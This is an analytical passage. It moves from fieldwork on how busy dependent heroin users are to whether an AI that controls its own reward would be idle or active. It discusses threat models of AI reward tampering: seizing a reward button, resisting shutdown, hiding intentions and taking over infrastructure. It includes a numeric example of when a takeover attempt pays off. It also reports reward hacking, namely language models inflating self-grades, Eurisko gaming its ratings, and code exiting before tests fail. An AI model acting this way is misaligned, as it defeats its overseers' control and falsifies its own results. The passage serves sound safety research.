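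McSweeney and Turnbull thought that controlled users were probably a minority of heroin users, and possibly a small one. They cite a US survey for 2003 in which 43% of the estimated 314,000 people who had taken heroin in the past year did not meet the criteria for dependence or abuse. People who aren't dependent have no daily need to meet, so they don't count against the image of the busy user as a general claim about dependent users. The counterexamples are in the third British group, whose members would fall ill without heroin and still led fairly ordinary lives.

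Researchers also miss people who use heroin only briefly. McSweeney and Turnbull cite Australian research in which over 60% of heroin users started and stopped in the same year. *Natural Recovery from Heroin Addiction*, a review of studies of people who stopped without treatment, says researchers had largely neglected the subject. Suppose 100 people in a city take up heroin each year, and 90 stop after one year while ten continue for 20. After 20 years the city has about 90 short-term users and 200 long-term ones at any time. A fieldworker would then meet mostly long-term users, even though only one beginner in ten continues that long. Long-term users have had years to learn how to get heroin, so a study of them tends to overstate how skilful the average user is.

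Fieldworkers can reply that they looked where most users were. Helmer and Vietorisz cite a 1970 survey of New York State that found no heroin users from the upper or upper-middle class, although its random sampling should have made such people easier to find. Middle-class people made up 15% of the heroin users, less than half their share of the whole sample. They had more to lose by admitting to heroin use, so the true share may have been higher, but dependent users with comfortable incomes were probably not common in New York at the time.

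### The hours nobody counted

The studies in the table rely mostly on what users said they did or on records of money and crimes. None timed a user's whole day, including the nod and the hours spent standing about.

Rocheleau and Kleiman did time one part of the daily search, which was how long it took to buy heroin once a user had the money. The ethnographers and users they consulted beforehand expected it to take almost no time. In late 1992 they had former users interview 32 current users in Boston once a week, and gave the participants digital watches to help them keep track of time. The researchers discarded 13 interviews after finding that one interviewer had invented some of his, which left 218.

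A purchase took 48 minutes on average, with a median of 39. Buyers spent about 39% of that time travelling, 41% waiting for the seller, and the rest making contact and completing the deal. One man left a bank at ten past twelve, took a bus and a train to a public phone where his dealer could call him back, and met the dealer at about half past one.

Someone who bought heroin three times a day and took the average time for each purchase would spend almost two and a half hours a day buying it, including about an hour of waiting. That is a substantial part of the day but well short of all of it, and it excludes the time needed to raise the money. Whether the waiting counts as being busy depends on the definition, because a user waiting by the phone can't do much else but isn't exerting himself either.

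Researchers could measure the rest of the day, counting the nod and the waiting separately, by phoning users at random times and asking what they were doing. If a user awake for 16 hours a day was hustling or copping in 40% of calls, he would be spending about six and a half hours a day on supply. No one has yet done this for users on the street, so "busy all day" partly describes how the day felt.

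### The charge of romanticising users

Fieldworkers have reasons to make users look enterprising. They depend on users' goodwill, often like them, and may want to defend them against people who despise them. A clever burglary is also more interesting to write about than an afternoon asleep. Preble and Casey's talk of adventure and challenge is especially open to the criticism that it makes users look too enterprising.

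Neale, Nettleton and Pickering (2012), in *The everyday lives of recovering heroin users*, tried to avoid such drama. They interviewed 40 people in southern England in 2009 and asked about everyday matters such as sleep, meals and housekeeping, as well as drugs. One chapter, "Filling the void", deals with boredom and how people occupied themselves in recovery. Before recovery, heroin and the search for it may have taken up much of their time, or the drug may have made empty hours easier to bear. Neale and colleagues recruited through treatment services, pharmacies and support groups, so they missed users who had no wish to stop.

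Points' *Are drug ethnographies necessary?*, an essay on a website about the history of drugs, reports a suggestion by Nancy Campbell and Susan Shaw that state-funded ethnography has become partly a way of delivering public health advice. They think its commitment to reducing harm could discourage findings that conflict with that aim. If so, recent researchers may be a little too ready to describe users as careful planners.

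The essay also responds to students who thought such studies exploited vulnerable people and had taught us all they could by the 1970s. It argues that stereotypes of drug users can last for decades while patterns of drug use keep changing, and that close observation can show where the stereotypes no longer fit. The work on fentanyl and xylazine is a good example, because researchers who expected to find hustlers like Preble and Casey's in Kensington would have had to change their minds.

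Fieldworkers also have a good answer to the charge that they romanticize heroin users. Bourgois and Schonberg's account of Petey's decline clearly doesn't praise his way of life, and the Harlem figures on income and drug use don't depend on whether the interviewers admired anyone.

It is harder to establish that users were skilled than that they were active. In Boston, newcomers often had to ask experienced users to buy heroin for them, which suggests that buying it took some knowledge. But users with long experience tended to take longer to buy heroin, so practice did not always make them quicker.

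Selection can make busy users seem more common than they are, but it can't account for what those users managed to do. Daily users in Harlem kept up their heroin supply for weeks with hardly any wages while researchers recorded it. The studies show that many dependent users without a secured supply are active and often skilful in getting heroin, but not what share of all heroin users lived like this or how many enjoyed it.

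## What the fieldwork implies for an agent that controls its own reward

Many dependent heroin users without a secured supply are busy getting more heroin. Several writers on AI have argued from this that an AI system in control of its own reward might be busy too. The fieldwork refutes the idea that hijacking an agent's reward is enough to make it idle. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that already has all the reward it can get, because few of the users fieldworkers met on the street were in that position for long.

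### The argument from heroin users

A wirehead is an agent that stimulates or controls its own reward directly. In *The Wirehead Problem*, an undated video talk about machine intelligence, Tyler argues that such an agent need not sit still in ecstasy, because the pleasant state may take effort to keep up. Tyler gives the example of heroin users, who have found a shortcut to pleasure but "still need cash to fund their habit", which can lead them into crime and violence. Tyler discusses this only briefly, and claims only that a wirehead might be active. The fieldwork supports that limited claim, although many users said they avoided violence and preferred shoplifting, begging or odd jobs.

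Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner took the comparison much further in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Mir-Montazeri is a doctor who has treated dependent users on a psychiatric ward. The two suggest that a person resembles an agent maximising a single quantity more and more as an addiction progresses. They compared users' behaviour with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of five instrumental goals, which help an agent achieve almost any final goal. In their view, users pursue three of the five: acquiring resources, improving their techniques and protecting their goal from change. Users also deceive relatives and doctors, they argue, because they need help from people who would refuse it if they knew what it was for.

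The street studies fit the claim about resources well. The claim that users protect their goal is harder to accept, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner admit it is a stretch. They reason that drug subcultures keep drawing users back to the drug. But Carter, on Edgewater Boulevard, saved towards a methadone programme, and many of the women Rosenbaum interviewed were relieved at first to be on methadone. These people were trying to weaken heroin's hold on them, which an agent that protected its goal would not do.

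Self-preservation is on Bostrom's list but is not one of the three goals that Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find in users. This difference matters because arguments that a reward-hijacked AI would be dangerous usually depend on self-preservation. Petey was dangerously ill, but he put off going to hospital so that he could collect $15. An AI with his priorities would go on collecting reward while it neglected the machine it ran on.

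Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, imagines people controlling a powerful AI with a button that gives it reward. He compares the button to an addictive drug. After a few doses a person or animal wants more, and so would the AI. It would work for button presses as long as people controlled the button, but Byrnes expects a capable enough system to try to seize the button and wipe out humanity so that nobody could turn it off.

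Before it seized its reward button, this AI would be much like a heroin user, since other people would control its supply and it would have to do something for each dose. Afterwards it would be more like a user who owned the poppy fields and the laboratory. The street studies describe nobody in that position, since even the juggler had to keep selling to get more.

### The case for an idle agent

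*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a forum question from an occasional reader of AI safety research, presents the opposite view. The writer asks why a superintelligent machine would turn the world into paperclips to raise its reward when it could simply raise the number that records that reward. The writer expects that advanced systems would most often "brick" themselves this way, no longer responding to commands and losing interest in everything else. Safeguards around the reward would only delay this, because a more intelligent system could get past them.

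Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules and goals. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts that Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing.

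Eurisko also produced a rule that searched for other rules with high ratings and added itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them, which earned it a very high rating of its own. Like the overnight program, this rule had hijacked its reward, but it presumably had to keep searching to get more credit. Lenat's remedy was to separate the code that judged Eurisko's performance from the code that Eurisko could change.

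Tomasik (2014) expects simple learning systems to wirehead only by accident. A robot built to seek light might end up pressed against a light bulb forever, and Tomasik thinks such machines would generally get stuck and accomplish little. A system that plans ahead might avoid wireheading. If it judges a proposed change to its reward by its current goals, it can foresee that the change would stop it from pursuing them. A planning agent would therefore take over its own reward only if it valued the reward itself, and the rest of the dispute is about such agents.

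Suppose that such an agent values only its reward signal, and that the signal will stay at its highest possible value whatever the agent does. Then the agent gains nothing by acting, and if acting has any downside, however small, its best choice is to do nothing. Heroin users don't contradict this argument, because their reward is gone within hours, whereas the agent's is assumed to last.

The argument for idleness works only if acting carries a small penalty. Without one, doing nothing is only as good as everything else, and the agent might carry on with whatever it was doing before. The argument also assumes that nothing threatens the supply, and this is the assumption that critics of the idle view attack.

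### The inference step by step

Written out in full, the argument from busy users to busy machines has three premises and two conclusions.

1. A dependent heroin user is a reward-hijacked agent.
2. Many dependent users spend much of the day on activity that serves the hijacked reward.
3. Therefore, a hijacked reward does not always make an agent idle.
4. An AI system that controlled its own reward would have the same reasons to act as a dependent user has.
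5. Therefore, such a system would stay active too.

Calling users reward-hijacked agents is fair but incomplete. Heroin acts on a reward system that evolved to favour things such as food and company, and much of what a daily user does serves the next dose. But users also have other goals. Ben Q. gave his wife nearly half the money he stole from a dealer, and Hank spent part of his inheritance on a motorcycle. Few people in the street studies match the single-minded maximiser that Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe.

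In the Harlem accounts, daily users spent almost all of their extra income from crime on heroin. This is evidence against the objection that all of a user's energy comes from the parts of their life that heroin has not captured, and that the captured part is idle.

The fieldwork disproves the claim that a hijacked reward always produces idleness, because a single well-documented group that stays busy would be enough, and there are several. This holds even though street recruitment favours busy users. A hijacked reward may still usually produce idleness, but testing that would take a representative sample, in which people such as Tetiana, who spent her days on the internet in Dnipro, appeared in their true proportion.

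The argument fails when it moves from users to AI systems. Users go out mainly because they will be ill within hours, have no heroin left and can't afford much. An AI system that could set its own reward would not have to buy it from anyone. It might stay busy for some other reason, but the fieldwork doesn't provide one.

The closest human evidence comes from people whose supply was secure for a while, and their behaviour varied. Petey stopped begging for two days when he had morphine. Ben went back to selling marijuana, and most of the Kentucky men who got their drugs legally were working. So people do not always become idle when they have enough. But all of them still needed food, money or company, so we can't tell from their behaviour what someone would do with unlimited heroin and no other concerns.

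### Why an agent might guard its supply

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, warned that once an agent finds an easy way to get high reward, it "won't be inclined to stop". That could describe a rat pressing its lever or a machine that defends itself against interference. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares an AI that alters its reward with people who take pleasure-giving drugs or have electrodes in their brains. This comparison is also ambiguous, because a person with an electrode might be active or inactive.

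*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a specific reason why such an agent would stay active. The paper compares an AI with a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once grown, the grizzly realises it can take the fish and no longer cares about the tricks. An AI's reward is a value in a computer's memory, so a system that understood this and could reach the memory could give itself the maximum reward at every step.

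However, the system's training pushes it to maximise its total reward over the whole future, and people who noticed the tampering might turn it off. It would therefore have reason to prevent a shutdown and to secure its supply of electricity and spare parts. The paper suggests that this could lead it to take control of much of human society and its infrastructure. It would also have reason to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan.

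An AI that controls its own reward would still need spare parts, because the computer that supplies the reward will wear out. This makes its position a little more like that of a heroin user, who has to keep finding more of the drug. But the computer may run for years before it fails, whereas the user needs another dose within hours, so the AI has much less reason to act today.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why an advanced agent might come to value the reward itself. Suppose people send the agent a large reward when something in the world pleases them, and it has to work out what that was. It may conclude that the sending of the reward pleased them. No observation can prove this wrong, because the reward arrives in either case. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's account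 of this research for a general audience, reports that on two assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

Even an agent whose goal has a clear limit may still have something to do after reaching it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent that has to make only ten paperclips. The agent can never be certain that there are ten, so checking again is always worth more to it than stopping. Similarly, an agent with maximum reward could always make its supply slightly safer. But each further precaution adds less than the one before, and if precautions have any downside, the agent will at some point stop adding them.

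A defender of the idle view might reply that an agent able to rewrite its reward could also set its estimate of the danger to zero, which would be much easier than taking over a power grid. Whether the agent would do this depends on what it maximises. Tomasik's point about planning applies here too. An agent that cares about future reward would judge, by its present estimate, that changing the estimate leaves the danger as it was, so it would gain nothing from the change. An agent that cares only about its current estimate of future reward would set the danger estimate to zero and then probably do nothing.

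### An illustration with numbers

How hard an agent would work to protect its reward depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. In an invented example, an agent gets 1 unit of reward at every step until something permanently interrupts it, and the risk of interruption at each step is p. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a unit of reward at the next step relative to a unit now.

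The agent's expected value, V, is 1 unit now plus the discounted value of being in the same position at the next step, provided that nothing has interrupted it. So V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, which rearranges to

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Suppose some protection, such as a guarded power supply, would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% per step. The last column of the table shows the largest share of the reward that the agent would give up at every step for this protection.

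| Discount factor γ | Value at 1% risk | Value at 0.1% risk | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 45% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 82% |

With γ = 0.99, protection raises the value from about 50 to 91. The agent benefits from protection if it keeps more than 50/91 of its reward, so it would give up as much as 45%. With γ = 0.5 it would give up less than 1%, because it gives little weight to the distant steps that protection would save. Both agents have the same hijacked reward and face the same danger, but the agent with γ = 0.5 is close to idle.

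Suppose the agent can make only one attempt to seize control. If it succeeds, the agent faces the lower risk, and if it fails, the reward ends at once. With the same figures and γ = 0.99, the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above about 55%. With γ = 0.5, the chance has to be above 99%.

Further protection is worth less. With γ = 0.99, cutting the risk again from 0.1% to 0.01% is worth at most 8% of the agent's reward, and removing the last 0.01% is worth about 1%. Once the risk is zero, the idle view is right, because the agent can gain nothing more by acting.

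By contrast, a user with no stock gets no heroin if he does nothing, so idleness is worth zero to him whatever his discount factor. If a dose is worth 1 unit and the effort of getting it counts as a loss of 0.8, he gains 0.2 by hustling, even if he never thinks beyond that dose. If going without also makes him ill, and the illness counts as a loss of 1 unit, he will put up with almost 2 units of effort. The agent in the example can never gain by putting in more effort than the 1 unit it receives.

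This difference explains why a short-sighted user can be so busy. Stephens and Levine thought that a user's schedule extended only as far as the next dose, but such a user would still have to hustle every day. The formula implies that if his supply arrived by itself, he would do very little to protect it.

The example may overstate how much reward the agent must give up to protect its power supply. If the agent could collect its full reward while guarding the supply, it would lose nothing, so even a short-sighted agent would have a slight reason to do it. The formula also holds only if the agent adds up future rewards in this way, which a trained system may not do.

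### Withdrawal, tolerance and other differences

Withdrawal gives users a reason to act that an AI might lack. Byrnes wonders whether people could build a system that is drawn to the reward button but feels little anxiety when the button is missing. Such a system would not have the user's urgency, but it could still give up a lot to protect its reward. The agent in the example suffers nothing when its reward stops, yet with γ = 0.99 it would give up 45% of that reward to prevent an interruption.

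Tolerance works more slowly, by making a habit more expensive. Yampolskiy claims that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, unlike drugs, does not produce tolerance, and that the appetite for it appears to be insatiable. An agent whose reward is a number in a computer's memory has no built-in tolerance either, but the number may have no upper limit. Yampolskiy describes a machine that sets out to convert the matter of the universe into memory so that it can store an ever larger number. That machine would be busier than any heroin user, although it would never need a larger reward to get the same effect.

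Users also have needs that heroin does not meet. Even when they have plenty of the drug, they must eat and find somewhere to sleep, and they get bored, as Ben did. Tomasik thinks that without boredom, or something like it, a learning animal may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst. A machine that maximised a single signal would have no such distractions. If its supply were perfectly safe, it might do less than a well-supplied user. If the supply were threatened, it could put all its effort into defending it, whereas even the most determined user has to sleep.

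Mixed motives also explain why some users want to be rid of their habit. Replying to a reader who raised this point, Byrnes attributes the wish to the many other drives that compete with the drug. Anyone who wanted an AI to care only about the button would remove its competing drives first. An AI that kept them might look for a way to escape its craving for reward, much as Carter did with his craving for heroin.

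Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner emphasize cognitive decline. They argue that users' mental abilities fall as addiction progresses, which limits the harm they can do, and that an AI has no such limit by default. A doctor on a psychiatric ward probably sees more of this decline than a fieldworker on the street. Agar's patients could plan a purchase in detail, and most of the users on Edgewater Boulevard had been injecting for decades. Abscesses, prison and lack of money probably restrained these users at least as much as any loss of intelligence.

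An AI would also escape most of those limits, so the two writers' warning does not depend on how quickly heroin users decline. But decline affects how well a user hustles more than whether he hustles. An AI that did not decline would be more dangerous if it were active, but no more likely to be active.

### Reward-seeking systems in 2025 and 2026

Language models can already inflate their own reward in simple tests. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports experiments on three tasks with the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When their self-assigned grades determined their reward, the models inflated the grades substantially without becoming more accurate. The effect was strongest in ambiguous tasks such as writing summaries. Inflation fell when the grades no longer affected the reward, though the models could remain overconfident. The models did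 not go idle, but a language model in a test like this answers whenever someone prompts it, so the result does not help decide between the two views.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes something closer to a secured supply. Developers would find out which unintended rewards an AI seeks and provide those that require few resources. The AI would get nearly the full reward after each task, with a small bonus for good work, as long as nobody caught it undermining the developers' control. The post compares this with feeding people so that they do not have to steal.

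On this account, an AI that had plenty of reward would try to take over only if it were more confident that it could seize control than that the developers would keep providing reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reaches a darker conclusion, largely because its agent has taken the reward without permission and expects to lose it if anyone finds out, whereas Redwood Research's agent has been promised that it can keep the reward if it behaves. Redwood Research does not expect the promise to be enough for a system vastly more powerful than humanity.

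The post also discusses whether a well-supplied AI would become lazy. A system that used to keep trying after its code had failed the tests ten times might give up sooner. In theory, a pure reward-seeker should work as hard for the small bonus as it did for the whole reward. Developers could train the AI to try harder, but this might cause what Redwood Research calls "hedonic adaptation", after which the old amount of reward would no longer satisfy it. That would be roughly equivalent to tolerance and would put the AI back in a position more like the heroin user's.

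In an informal trial, the post's author offered Claude 4.6 Opus, an Anthropic model, a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. This did not settle the matter, because the model may have had none or may have treated such preferences as something to deny.

A related proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), would train an AI so that its tendency to cheat for reward came from one motive, the wish to score well on the current task. Developers would then promise it the maximum score in advance. That motive should then give the AI no reason to prefer one action over another, so its other motives would determine what it does. For example, a coding system might otherwise cheat by making its program exit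 before the tests could fail. With the maximum score promised, it would have no need to cheat and could try to fix the program instead.

This AI would keep working even with its supply of reward secured, because it cared about something besides the score. Redwood Research warns that the AI might also lose its drive to retry hard problems or to think carefully before acting. Cheating that had become a reflex would continue, since promising the AI a score would not affect it. When Redwood Research published the proposal, it was still running experiments and had no results.
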